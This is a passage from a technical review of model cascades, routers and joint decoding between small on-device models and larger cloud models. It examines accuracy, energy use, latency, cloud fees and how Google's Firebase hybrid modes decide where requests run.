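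High uncertainty can also disadvantage a group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention withholds more answers from them. In a cascade, more of their inputs go to the larger model, so they wait longer and more of their data leaves the device. Without a connection, those inputs get no answer.

Stricter thresholds can protect groups from errors, but the model then answers fewer questions. Salem and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty and found that a single threshold left the worst group with an error rate above 10% in 70% to 96% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group lowered that share of trials to between 1% and 5%. A single threshold strict enough that the model answered equally few questions did about as well, at 1% to 9%, so most of the protection came from answering fewer questions.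 Neither approach equalizes coverage across groups, so developers have to measure it for each one.

Compression can widen the gap in accuracy between typical and unusual inputs. Bouguerra and colleagues compared accuracy on animals photographed against typical and untypical backgrounds. Simple quantization widened the relative gap by 2.6 points with 8-bit weights and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. A method that rotates the network's internal values before rounding them avoided the increase at 8 and 6 bits, but the gap still grew by 4 points at 4 bits.

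## Experiments that pair a small model with a larger one

Researchers have tested three main ways of sharing the work between a small model and a larger one:

- **Cascade.** This is the design assumed so far, which defers when the small model's confidence is too low. Viola and Jones used a cascade of classifiers to detect faces in 2001. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2023, brought the idea to commercial language models. It learns in which order to call them and when to stop, within the user's budget.
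- **Learned router.** A separate predictor picks a model from the input alone, before either model has answered. RouteLLM, by Ong and colleagues, learned this choice from data on which models' answers people preferred.
- **Joint decoding.** Both models work on the same answer, and the device asks for help only with single tokens.

A router runs only one model per input. If the small model uses 8 units of compute, the large one uses 26, and half of the inputs go to the large one, a router uses 17 units on average and a cascade uses 21. The cascade uses more because it runs the small model on every input, but this lets it base its decision on the small model's output.

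Developers can also train the small model either to solve a problem itself or to call the larger model for help. *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* (2025) describes an on-device language model trained this way. Its replies were shorter on average than those of a model that had to solve every problem itself, partly because a call for help takes few tokens.

### A calibrated cascade

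Zhang and colleagues, who derived the deferral threshold used earlier, built a cascade called CAUC for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. It works as follows:

1. Run both models on a calibration set and fit a separate temperature for each, so that a confidence of 0.8 means about the same for both.
2. Set the threshold to the large model's accuracy on the calibration set. This is the cost rule with no penalty for calls.
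3. Accept the small model's answer if its confidence reaches the threshold, and call the large model otherwise.
4. For the deferred inputs, either use the large model's answer or combine both models' scores. To choose, take the calibration examples on which the small model was the more confident of the two. Combine the scores only if the small model alone was right more often than the large model alone.

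To combine the scores, CAUC divides each model's raw scores by its temperature and standardizes them, which gives $q_s$ and $q_l$. It then averages them, weighted by the confidences $p_s$ and $p_l$:

$$z = \frac{p_s\,q_s + p_l\,q_l}{p_s + p_l}$$

Suppose the small model's top answer is A, with a confidence of 0.60, and its standardized scores are 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B. The large model's top answer is B, with a confidence of 0.55, and its scores are 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B. The confidence-weighted averages are 0.67 for A and 0.49 for B, so the final answer is A, even though the device deferred the question to the large model.

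The main test paired Ministral-3-8B with Gemma-4-26B and measured compute in billions of parameters. The table shows results on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The value for random deferral follows from the two models' accuracies.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 75.9% | 8.0 |
| RouteLLM | 78.4% | 16.0 |
| FrugalGPT | 78.6% | 17.7 |
| Random deferral at CAUC's rate | 77.4% | 20.4 |
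| Cascade using the gap between the top two answers | 79.8% | 20.3 |
| CAUC | 80.6% | 20.4 |
| Large model only | 79.1% | 26.0 |
| Both models on every question, combined | 80.7% | 34.0 |

CAUC used an average of 20.44 units per question. The small model used 8 units on every question and the large model used 26 each time it was called, so CAUC called the large model for about 48% of the questions. It avoided about half of the calls but used only 21% fewer units than the large model alone. With a small model that used 1 unit, the same calls would have cut the total by 48%. If the small model runs on a phone, the data centre saves about half of its work, but the phone's battery has to supply the 8 units.

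In the image tests, the small network needed 5% of the large one's computation. On ImageNet, CAUC deferred half of the photographs to the large network. This used 45% less computation than running the large network on every photograph, and accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 80.6% for the large network alone.

Both CAUC and the simpler cascade beat the large language model on MMLU, which is possible because the small and large models get different questions wrong. Combining the two models' scores probably explains much of CAUC's extra 0.8 points, but it requires a list of options that both models can score. A phone assistant that writes free text can't use it in this form.

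Zhang and colleagues also tried cascades of up to seven image classifiers, always ending with the same large one. The cascade of four used the least computation, 63% less than the large model alone, and was 0.7 points less accurate. Each further model added more computation than it saved.

CAUC is easy to update when a developer replaces one of the models. Fitting it took 12 seconds, compared with 156 to 4,891 seconds for the routers, not counting the time to run the language models on the calibration questions.

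### Gatekeeper

CAUC leaves the small model as it is. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, instead retrain it to be confident only where it is right. Their method, Gatekeeper, starts from a trained small model and continues training with the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{right}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{wrong}}$$

$L_{\text{right}}$ covers the examples the model currently gets right and rewards higher confidence in those answers. $L_{\text{wrong}}$ covers its mistakes and rewards spreading the probability evenly over all classes. With ten classes, a wrong answer given with confidence near 1 adds about 2.3 to $L_{\text{wrong}}$, and an even spread adds nothing. Neither part trains the model toward the right answer on an example it gets wrong, so a low $\alpha$ favors low confidence on difficult inputs over learning to classify them. The method adds no computation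 on the device.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the result with a deferral score, which is 0 if deferral is no better than random and 1 if the device defers all of the small model's mistakes before any of its correct answers. Lowering $\alpha$ raised the score for image classifiers, language models and models that describe pictures, but generally made the small model less accurate. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model paired with a 7-billion-parameter one, they report that the score rose 7-fold and 10-fold on two sets of science questions. The score can't exceed 1, so the untuned model must have scored at most about 0.14 and 0.10, barely better than random deferral. Prompting the model to be less confident did not reliably help.

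Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested Gatekeeper on small photographs with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7:

| Model | Cascade accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Deferral score, CIFAR-10 | Cascade accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Deferral score, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only, untuned | 75.2% | 0.67 | 35.7% | 0.50 |
| Gatekeeper, α = 0.1 | 58.4% | 0.86 | 68.7% | 0.99 |
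| Gatekeeper, α = 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.74 | 72.9% | 0.75 |
| Gatekeeper, α = 0.9 | 92.2% | 0.69 | 74.4% | 0.67 |
| Large model only | 94.1% | – | 77.1% | – |

The setting with the best deferral score gave the least accurate cascade on both datasets. The score measures how well the small model's confidence separates its mistakes from its correct answers, so a model that gets few inputs right can still score well if its confidence is higher on those few than on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the cascade with $\alpha = 0.1$ was even less accurate than the untuned small model alone. The large model is wrong on only 5.9% of photographs, so the small model must have given wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 on at least 36% of all photographs. Gatekeeper is meant to prevent such confident errors, and the paper doesn't explain why they occurred.

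The most accurate setting, $\alpha = 0.9$, hardly changed the deferral score on CIFAR-10. It improved the score more on CIFAR-100, but the cascade deferred 79% of the photographs there to the large model. Mitra and colleagues also report a tenfold cut in emissions on CIFAR-100, which is implausible when the large model still runs on most inputs.

Corrupted photographs caused two problems. With mild noise on CIFAR-10, the large model was still 84% accurate and the small one 67%, but the deferral score fell to as low as 0.35 under noise, so the cascade made poor use of the large model. With severe noise on CIFAR-100, both models were less than 10% accurate, and deferral could no longer help.

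When the photographs changed gradually over 30 frames, the cascade deferred to the larger model less often. On CIFAR-10, the deferral rate fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%, while accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. A developer who monitored only the number of calls to the larger model could mistake this for an improvement.

### Deferral from microcontrollers

In *EdgeBoost*, Said and Landsiedel (2025) tested cascades with much smaller models, including three versions of MCUNet, a network for microcontrollers. EdgeBoost applies temperature scaling, measures confidence as the gap between the two highest probabilities, and sends the image to the cloud if the gap is too small. The cloud model classified 86% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

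| Model on the device | Parameters | Accuracy alone | Share sent to match the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet-in0 | 0.75 million | 41.5% | 83% |
| MCUNet-in2 | 0.73 million | 60.9% | 73% |
| MCUNet-in4 | 1.73 million | 68.4% | 60% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.5 million | 67.5% | 73% |

Matching the cloud model's accuracy therefore required sending it most photographs, but sending fewer also helped. MCUNet-in0 reached about 68% accuracy by sending 40% of its photographs, whereas sending a random 40% would have given 59%.

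Said and Landsiedel credit calibration with accuracy gains of up to 8 percentage points, but they compare models at the same threshold, where the calibrated models sent more inputs to a cloud model or withheld more. In a CIFAR-100 test without a cloud model, at a threshold of 0.3, the calibrated model was 86% accurate and withheld 25% of inputs, while the uncalibrated model was 78% accurate and withheld 11%. The uncalibrated model might have done just as well with a higher threshold.

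EdgeBoost was also compared with a learned router, a small extra network on the device that is trained together with the device's classifier. When 30% of the photographs went to the cloud, the router reached 76.8% and EdgeBoost 76.6%. Random deferral would have given 71.3%. The router's advantage is too small to justify much extra memory on a microcontroller.

Said and Landsiedel estimated that the paired models would take an average of 124 ms per photograph, compared with 148 ms for always using the cloud. They added up published running times and an assumed network delay of 50 ms. The 73% of photographs that are deferred to the cloud would take 164 ms each, longer than with the cloud alone, because they have to wait for the small model first.

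### Learned deferral and uncertainty on eye photographs

A learned rule for deferring cases can fail when inputs change. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares two learned methods with five uncertainty methods for deferring difficult cases to a human expert. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed the disease. All methods used a 50-layer network, which is far too large to run on a microcontroller.

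The learned methods treat "defer" as an additional answer. A penalty set during training determines how readily the model defers, so each new deferral rate requires retraining, whereas the uncertainty methods need only a new threshold. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, calculated on the images the model did not defer.

On familiar images, both learned methods improved as they deferred more images, up to about 15% for one and 40% for the other, and then got worse. One method had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Small changes in the cost setting also led to large changes in the deferral rate.

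Monte Carlo dropout got worse as it deferred more, while three other uncertainty methods improved: plain softmax confidence, a Bayesian network that learns a distribution for each weight, and SWAG, which samples ten networks from a distribution fitted to the weights visited during training.

Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the images. Blur had little effect on most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more, while one learned method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly. On real photographs from a different camera, every model classified so poorly that testing deferral was pointless.

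The uncertainty methods also had unstable thresholds. A small change in the threshold could make a model defer everything, and the Bayesian network's useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Developers can partly avoid this problem by ranking calibration examples by uncertainty and setting the threshold to defer, for instance, the most uncertain 20%. But on a chip that stores the score as an 8-bit number between 0 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so many of the Bayesian network's scores would become identical.

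The study supports starting with an uncertainty threshold when inputs may change, but it covers only one disease and two learned methods. Learned rules can also use information that is missing from the small model's confidence, as Jitkrittum and colleagues showed with a large model that specialized in dogs.

### Asking for help with single tokens

A long answer may need help in only a few places. Joint decoding builds on speculative decoding, in which the small model drafts a token and the large model checks it. If the small model gave the token a probability of $x$ and the large model gives it $y$, the large model accepts it with probability

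$$\min\left(1, \frac{y}{x}\right)$$

If the small model proposes a token with probability $x = 0.6$ and the large model gives that token probability $y = 0.3$, the system accepts it with a 50% chance. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does. The finished text then follows the large model's probabilities exactly, but the large model has to check every token.

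Checking every token creates a lot of network traffic, because the large model needs the small one's probabilities to choose a replacement. *Communication-Efficient Hybrid Language Model via Uncertainty-Aware Opportunistic and Compressed Transmission* (Oh et al., 2025) reports a calculated upload of up to 92 kB per token for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At that rate, a 100-token answer would require uploading 9.2 MB.

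The system skips the check when the small model's uncertainty is low, which it estimates by slightly disturbing the model and seeing whether its prediction changes. When it asks for a check, it sends only the most likely tokens. In simulations, it skipped 74.8% of the checks and sent 2.6% of the usual data for the rest, while keeping 97.4% of the accuracy. The upload for 100 tokens falls to about 60 kB. An earlier version, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Inference with On-Device Small and Remote Large Language Models* (2024), skipped 46% of the checks and didn't shorten the list of probabilities.

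Even 60 kB is far more data than sending the whole question would use, since a typical text question takes up less than 1 kB. Joint decoding doesn't keep the question private either, because the large model needs the question and the answer so far to check a token.

The main advantage of having a large model check only some of a small model's tokens is that the large model does less work. In *Synera*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a Pixel 7 phone and a small Jetson computer. Token confidence alone was a poor guide to which tokens needed checking. Only 16% of the small model's tokens had confidence above 0.8, so that threshold would send most of them to the large model, but lowering it to 0.7 made news summaries 30% worse. Synera therefore also measures how much attention each token receives during generation, and sends the large model groups of tokens with low confidence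 and high attention. Choosing tokens at random, with the same number of checks, gave much worse summaries.

Synera got 72.1% of common-sense questions right with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the device and a 70-billion-parameter one in the cloud. The small model alone got 62.6%, sending whole questions with high perplexity to the large model gave 64.6%, and the large model alone got 76.8%. The saving is unclear because the paper describes cloud costs both as 8.2% to 16.5% lower and as reduced *to* 8.2% to 16.5%.

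Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CIAR*, apply joint decoding to image generators that build a picture token by token. Skies and smooth surfaces are easy to predict, whereas edges and fine textures are harder. For each possible token, CIAR's small model predicts a lower and an upper probability. If $\delta_i$ is the width of this interval for token $i$, the uncertainty is

$$u = \left(\sum_i \delta_i\right) \times \text{standard deviation of the } \delta_i$$

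The device keeps tokens with low $u$ and sends the others to the cloud, which also generates the first few percent of the picture. One weakness of the formula is that $u$ is zero whenever all the intervals are equally wide, even if they are very wide.

The table shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of two large models. FID compares generated pictures with real ones, and a lower FID means better pictures.

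| How the device chooses tokens | FID, LlamaGen | Cloud calls | FID, Anole | Cloud calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model for every token | 23.7 | 100% | 19.9 | 100% |
| At random | 30.2 | 36% | 52.4 | 40% |
| Softmax confidence | 31.1 | 36% | 51.0 | 41% |
| Entropy | 24.6 | 52% | 32.4 | 40% |
| CIAR | 24.2 | 30% | 23.9 | 30% |

Softmax confidence did no better than random choice, probably because many image tokens are almost interchangeable and split the probability. CIAR nearly preserved LlamaGen's quality with 70% fewer calls, but made Anole's FID 20% worse. The amount of data sent may fall by less than 70%, because the device also sends information about the tokens it accepted. Ye and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.9 to 2.5 times on a desktop graphics card, so the gain on a phone is unknown.

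### Comparing cascades with simpler options

Random deferral is the minimum that a confidence signal has to beat, and CAUC's advantage over it on MMLU was 3.1 points.

Always using the large model is a necessary comparison too, but it can make a cascade look good if the large model is a poor choice for its cost. A single mid-sized model is often a harder test. Zhang and colleagues report results for two other models on the same tasks, which makes this comparison possible:

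| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, cost 4 | Ministral-3-14B, cost 14 | CAUC, cost 20–25 | Gemma-4-26B, cost 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 78.7% | 80.6% | 79.1% |
| Logic | 58.5% | 56.5% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Mathematics | 36.2% | 50.1% | 48.0% | 45.9% |
| Medicine | 58.1% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Physical common sense | 85.7% | 85.9% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| Social common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.4% | 76.4% |

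On average, the 14-billion-parameter model was only 1.5 points less accurate than the CAUC cascade and used about a third less compute. It was more accurate than the cascade in mathematics, and on MMLU it was more accurate than RouteLLM and used less compute. For social common sense, the 4-billion-parameter model matched the cascade's accuracy with a fifth of the compute. None of the single models used about as much compute as the cascade, so the fairest comparison is missing. Parameter counts are also only a rough measure of compute.

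A 14-billion-parameter model is too large for most phones, so it would run in the cloud and receive every question. For a phone or a microcontroller, it is more useful to compare the small-large pair with the best single model that fits on the device. MCUNet-in4 alone is as accurate as MCUNet-in0 is when it sends 40% of its photographs to the cloud. In the Synera tests, a 7-billion-parameter model alone got twice as many common-sense questions right as a 0.16-billion-parameter model helped by a 13-billion-parameter model.

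Using a better model on the device also makes deferral more effective. In Said and Landsiedel's comparison with the router, MobileNetV3-Large was right on 75.7% of photographs without sending any to the cloud, almost as many as a version half its size that sent 30%. When MobileNetV3-Large also sent 30%, accuracy rose to 79.7%, nearly matching the cloud model's 79.9%.

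## Measurements of energy, time and money

Evaluations of most of the cascades described so far count parameters or calls to the cloud. These counts don't directly determine how much battery charge a cascade uses, how long users wait, or how much developers pay each month, because the same model can use many times more energy on one machine than on another.

### A million queries on local and data-centre hardware

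Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 local models on over a million queries, using eight accelerators, the chips that run the models. They measure efficiency in two ways:

$$\text{intelligence per watt} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{average power}}, \qquad \text{intelligence per joule} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{average energy per query}}$$

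Intelligence per joule is more useful than intelligence per watt for a battery-powered device, because a chip that draws a tenth of the power but takes ten times as long uses the same amount of energy. The inverse of intelligence per joule is the average energy used per correct answer.

About half of the queries were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning questions. On the ChatGPT prompts, a local model succeeded if a language model judged its reply at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The best single local model of 2025 succeeded on 71.3% of the queries, up from 23.2% for the best of 2023.

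That model, GPT-OSS-120B, has 120 billion parameters, but it counts as local because Saad-Falcon and colleagues define a local model as one that uses at most 20 billion parameters for each token, regardless of how many it stores. GPT-OSS-120B takes up about 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and it ran on a Mac with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-8B, which is closer to what a phone can hold, handled 57.5%.

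Choosing the best local model for each query raised the share to 88.7%, but this choice used the correct answers, so a device that had to choose without them would do worse. Luck also raises the figure. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time, though luck explains less for real models because they often make the same mistakes.

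### Why data centres use less energy per answer

The table shows the energy that Qwen3-8B used per correct answer on the M4 Max and on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip.

| Hardware | Queries at once | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| M4 Max | 1 | 26.3 kJ |
| B200 | 1 | 11.5 kJ |
| B200 | 64 | 1.0 kJ |

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token. The B200 reads up to 8,000 GB per second and the M4 Max 546 GB, so the M4 Max takes longer per token and draws power for longer.

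Batching widens the gap because the chip can read each weight once and use it for 64 queries. Going from one query to a batch of 64 raised the B200's power from 255 W to 883 W but cut its energy per query from 6,449 J to 548 J. By these figures, one query alone takes about 25 seconds and a batch of 64 takes about 40 seconds. A person using a laptop rarely has 64 queries to run at once.

The M4 Max's disadvantage on single queries is uncertain because the figures for its power conflict. Its accuracy and intelligence per watt imply about 350 W, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues give 145 W as the lowest power among their main accelerators, which fits only the M4 Max. If it drew 145 W for the same length of time, it would use about 10.8 kJ per correct answer, slightly less than the B200 running one query at a time. With batched queries, the B200 would still use one-eleventh as much energy as the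 M4 Max.

Energy savings therefore come from using a smaller model, not from moving a model onto the user's own computer when a data centre could run the same model in batches.

### What the routing simulation leaves out

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. A router sent each query either to one of four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on an M4 Max, or to Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip that handled 16 queries at once. The small models could answer 80.7% of the queries. A perfect router would send them exactly those queries, saving 80.4% of the energy and 73.8% of the cost of using Qwen3-235B for everything. A router that was right 80% of the time would save 64.3% of the energy and 59.0% of the cost.

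The savings at 80% accuracy are 80% of the perfect router's savings because the simulation sends every misrouted query to the cloud. Routing mistakes in the simulation can therefore waste energy but never lead to a wrong answer. A real router also leaves some queries with a small model that answers them incorrectly, and these reach the cloud only if the system detects the error.

The next table shows what happens to 100 queries if it doesn't notice, assuming that the cloud model is always right and that, except in the last row, the router is equally accurate on queries the small models can and can't answer.

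| Small models and router | Answered locally | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 80% router, errors caught | 64.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Four models, 80% router | 68.4 | 3.9 | 5.6% |
| Four models, 60% router | 56.1 | 7.7 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B only, 80% router | 54.5 | 8.5 | 15.6% |
| Four models, every query stays local | 100 | 19.3 | 19.3% |

Unnoticed errors make the energy savings look better, because more queries stay local. The most worrying case is in the last row, where a "router" that never calls the cloud is right 80.7% of the time, so it meets the 80% standard while getting almost a fifth of the answers wrong. Router accuracy doesn't measure whether the system can tell easy queries from hard ones.

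A confidence threshold on the small model's answers can catch some of the errors. If it defers three quarters of the wrong answers in the second row and a tenth of the right ones, selective risk falls from 5.6% to 1.6% and the number of local answers from 68 to 59.

The 80.7% may itself be too high. It equals the average of the study's figures for the share of queries that at least one model with up to 20 billion active parameters could answer, which were 98.4% for chat and 63.0% for reasoning. Those models include GPT-OSS-120B, which was not one of the four in the simulation. The "cost" savings are also not specific to local hardware, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculated them from cloud providers' prices for the small and large models.

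### Phones

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested an iPhone 16 Pro separately, on a subset of the queries. The table compares the phone with two larger machines. All three ran Qwen3-4B at 4 bits.

| Hardware | Accuracy | Power | Time per query | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 9.5 W | 36.8 s | 0.9 kJ |
| M4 Max | 44.5% | 240 W | 3.5 s | 1.9 kJ |
| Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 44.5% | 220 W | 2.5 s | 1.2 kJ |

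The phone used the least energy per correct answer but took more than ten times as long as the other two machines. The reported advantage in intelligence per watt is about sevenfold, but dividing the accuracy figures in the table by the power figures gives about twentyfold. Each machine handled one query at a time.

*The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) measured the energy used by models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on a Pixel 8, an iPhone 14 and a server with an Nvidia A100. When the server handled 100 prompts at once, it used an average of 48% less energy per token than the iPhone running the same model, and 65% less than the Pixel. When it handled one prompt at a time, it used more energy than either phone. Larger versions of the models used an average of 132% more energy per token than smaller ones, so the choice of model affected energy use about as much as the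 choice of machine.

The server measurements leave out cooling and other overheads. Guégain and Coignion assume that these multiply the server's energy by about 1.8 and that charger losses multiply the phone's by 1.25. With both included, the iPhone would need roughly a third more electricity than the batched server. They estimate a much larger gap in carbon emissions, with the phone emitting five to seven times as much as the server, because they assume that people replace their phones when the battery wears out after 1,000 charges. If people replace their phones earlier for other reasons, running a model on the phone adds less to emissions.

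The user's battery usually lasts longer if the model runs elsewhere. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that polishing text on a phone took at least 38% more power than sending it to the cloud. In *As We May Search* (2026), an M1 laptop used 99 J per question with a local 7-billion-parameter model and 2 J with a remote model. The phone figure probably includes the screen and other parts that run either way, while the laptop figure covers only the processors. *As We May Search* also estimates the remote model's total, including the server, at about 1,400 J. This total relies on published estimates of server energy, so it is weaker evidence than measurements of the same model in both places.

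Estimates of battery drain vary with the length of the answers. The iPhone 16 Pro used an average of 350 J per query, and at that rate a battery the size of the iPhone 14's would last for about 130 queries. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which a phone handled about 500 prompts per charge. In *Enabling On-Device LLMs Personalization with Smartphone Sensing* (2024), a Pixel 8 Pro lost 3% of its charge in five minutes of running a model, a rate that would empty the battery in under three hours.

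Slowing the chip down can save power. Zou and colleagues cut power use by 44% in the phone's memory and neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for running neural networks, and still got more than 10 tokens per second, about twice as fast as people read.

### Waiting for an answer

In Guégain and Coignion's tests, the phones produced their first token after 0.24 to 1.41 seconds, and the batched server after 0.12 to 0.62 seconds. The server's times don't appear to include mobile network delay, so the phone may often respond first.

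At 10 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes 20 seconds to generate. If the device needs the whole answer to calculate its confidence and then defers to a larger model, the user waits those 20 seconds before the question leaves the phone. A probe that runs before the model writes anything could let the device send the question after about a second.

Early deferral still uses some energy, because the phone has to process the question first. On most of the models in *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026), processing a token of the question took more energy than writing a token of the answer. Deferring early therefore saves very little when the question is long and the answer is one word.

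### Radio and computation on microcontrollers

The survey *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026) reports that sending data takes orders of magnitude more energy than processing it on the chip. The difference depends on the task and the radio. Radio options include LTE-M, a mobile network for small devices, and LoRaWAN, a long-range system that can carry only short messages. In *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes*, Karic, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by every step on an ESP32-S3 microcontroller that identifies birds.

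| Step | Photograph, 20 KB | Sound clip, 64 KB |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 112 mJ | 277 mJ |
| Classify on the chip | 246 mJ | 38 mJ |
| Send the recording over LTE-M | 2,128 mJ | 3,465 mJ |
| Send only the label over LTE-M | 1,515 mJ | 1,515 mJ |
| Send only the label over LoRaWAN | 237 mJ | 237 mJ |

Sending a sound recording took about 90 times as much energy as classifying it, but sending a photograph took only 9 times as much as classifying it. Over LTE-M, sending a one-byte label took 71% as much energy as sending a photograph, because nearly all the energy for sending the label was used while waiting for the network to release the connection.

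If the device keeps its labels and sends only the photographs it is unsure about, classifying on the chip saves energy as long as it sends fewer than 88% of all photographs. If it has to report every label over LTE-M, this break-even deferral rate falls to 60%.

Karic and colleagues estimate that a device taking one photograph an hour would last 1.2 years on a battery if it sent every photograph, and 5.9 years if it classified them itself and sent only the labels over LoRaWAN. By the same formula, sending one photograph in five to a larger model over LTE-M would reduce the 5.9 years to about 3.2, even if the second radio used no power while idle. A less accurate or less certain small model therefore shortens battery life, even if it takes no more energy to run.

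The saving can be larger on a medical device. *A Capsule-Sized Multi-Wavelength Wireless Optical System for Edge-AI-Based Classification of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2026) describes a sensor that either classifies its readings itself or sends them over Bluetooth. Nine classifications followed by one transmission used 12% of the charge needed for ten transmissions.

### The cost of sampling several answers

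Agreement among samples was one of the better confidence signals for small language models, but generating those samples on a phone takes time and energy. If an iPhone 16 Pro generated one answer and then five more, one after another, it would take 3.7 minutes and use 2.1 kJ, nearly 5% of the capacity of a battery the size of the iPhone 14's.

Generating the samples together takes much less energy than generating them one at a time, because much of a phone's NPU sits idle while it writes a single answer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) used this idle capacity on a OnePlus 12 to write eight answers at once with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. This kept the phone below 5 W and used less energy than writing one answer with the 3-billion-parameter version. A developer may therefore be able to sample several answers for a better confidence signal instead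 of using a larger model. The benefit shrinks with larger batches, because at 16 answers, calculating token probabilities on the phone's main processor took about half of the time.

Measurements on part of a data-centre chip show a similar pattern. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered questions from two datasets:

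| Step | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 4.14 s | 0.75 s |
| Ten samples, generated together | 4.41 s | 1.28 s |
| Comparing their meanings | 0.18 s | 0.13 s |

Generating ten samples and computing their semantic entropy roughly doubled the total time for CoQA and nearly tripled it for SQuAD, rather than multiplying it by eleven. Generating the samples took far longer than comparing them, as *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) also found with an 8-billion-parameter model.

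A probe is faster still. The one in *SpanUQ* (2026), which marks doubtful parts of an answer, added less than 50 milliseconds to answers that took 2 to 5 seconds on a data-centre chip. Most of the expense comes before deployment. Labelling the training data cost about $1,000 in calls to a stronger model, and generating the answers took about 40 hours of chip time. A developer with many users can easily spread that cost across them, whereas sampling requires extra computation for every question each user asks.

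### One month of cloud fees

In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheap model. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger one, cost $10 and $50. Suppose an app's users ask a million questions a month, each with 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Astra would cost $5,000 a month for input and $15,000 for output, while Luna would cost $50 for input and $150 for output.

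| Setup | Monthly fee |
|---|---|
| Astra for every question | $20,000 |
| Luna first, Astra for 30% | $6,200 |
| Phone first, Astra for 30% | $6,000 |
| Luna for every question | $200 |
| Phone first, Luna for 30% | $60 |

Deferring only 30% of the questions to Astra saves about $14,000, almost all of which could be saved without a model on the phone. Using the phone instead of Luna as the first stage saves another $200, but users would pay about $24 in total for electricity if each answer takes 350 J and a kilowatt-hour costs 20 cents.

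Delaying requests to the larger model can save more money than answering some questions on the phone. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists discounts of 30% on background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% on those that can wait up to eight. If the 30% discount applied to the $6,000 of deferred questions in the example, it would save $1,800. A wildlife camera could tolerate the wait better than a phone assistant.

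Luna's fees are so low that, if a mistake costs $1, using the phone's model for every question saves money only if that model makes fewer than 200 additional mistakes per million questions, or 0.02 percentage points. A small model that is clearly less accurate than Luna can't meet that limit, however well it estimates its uncertainty, unless keeping the data on the device or working offline is worth more than the fee.

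## Deployed products and what they keep private

Privacy is often a better reason than saving money for running a model on the device, but how much a product keeps private depends on what triggers a call to the server. In most of the experiments so far, the trigger was the small model's uncertainty. Google and Apple document different triggers.

### Google's four modes

Android apps can use Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, to call either Gemini Nano on the phone or a larger Gemini model in the cloud. The developer picks one of four modes, which Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps* defines as follows:

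| Mode | First choice | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer on-device | Phone | Cloud |
| Only on-device | Phone | Error |
| Prefer in-cloud | Cloud | Phone if offline, otherwise an error |
| Only in-cloud | Cloud | Error |

None of these modes uses the model's confidence. The software checks only whether the on-device model is available and supports the type of request, so a wrong answer from the phone doesn't trigger a call to the cloud. If a phone hasn't downloaded the model yet, Firebase doesn't start the download, and either uses the cloud or reports an error. The same app can therefore process a question locally on one phone but send it to the cloud from another. Developers can check afterwards where each answer came from.

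Developers can also write their own rules. Google's *Hybrid inference* lists network delay, battery level, processor load and query complexity as possible criteria. Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses custom rules for its proofreading and rewriting tools. Kakao Mobility uses them in a parcel service that extracts names and addresses from messages. Google doesn't say what either app's rules are. Of these criteria, query complexity is the closest to uncertainty, but it has to be judged from the question alone, and Nguyen's router, which also used only the question, worked poorly on a new dataset.

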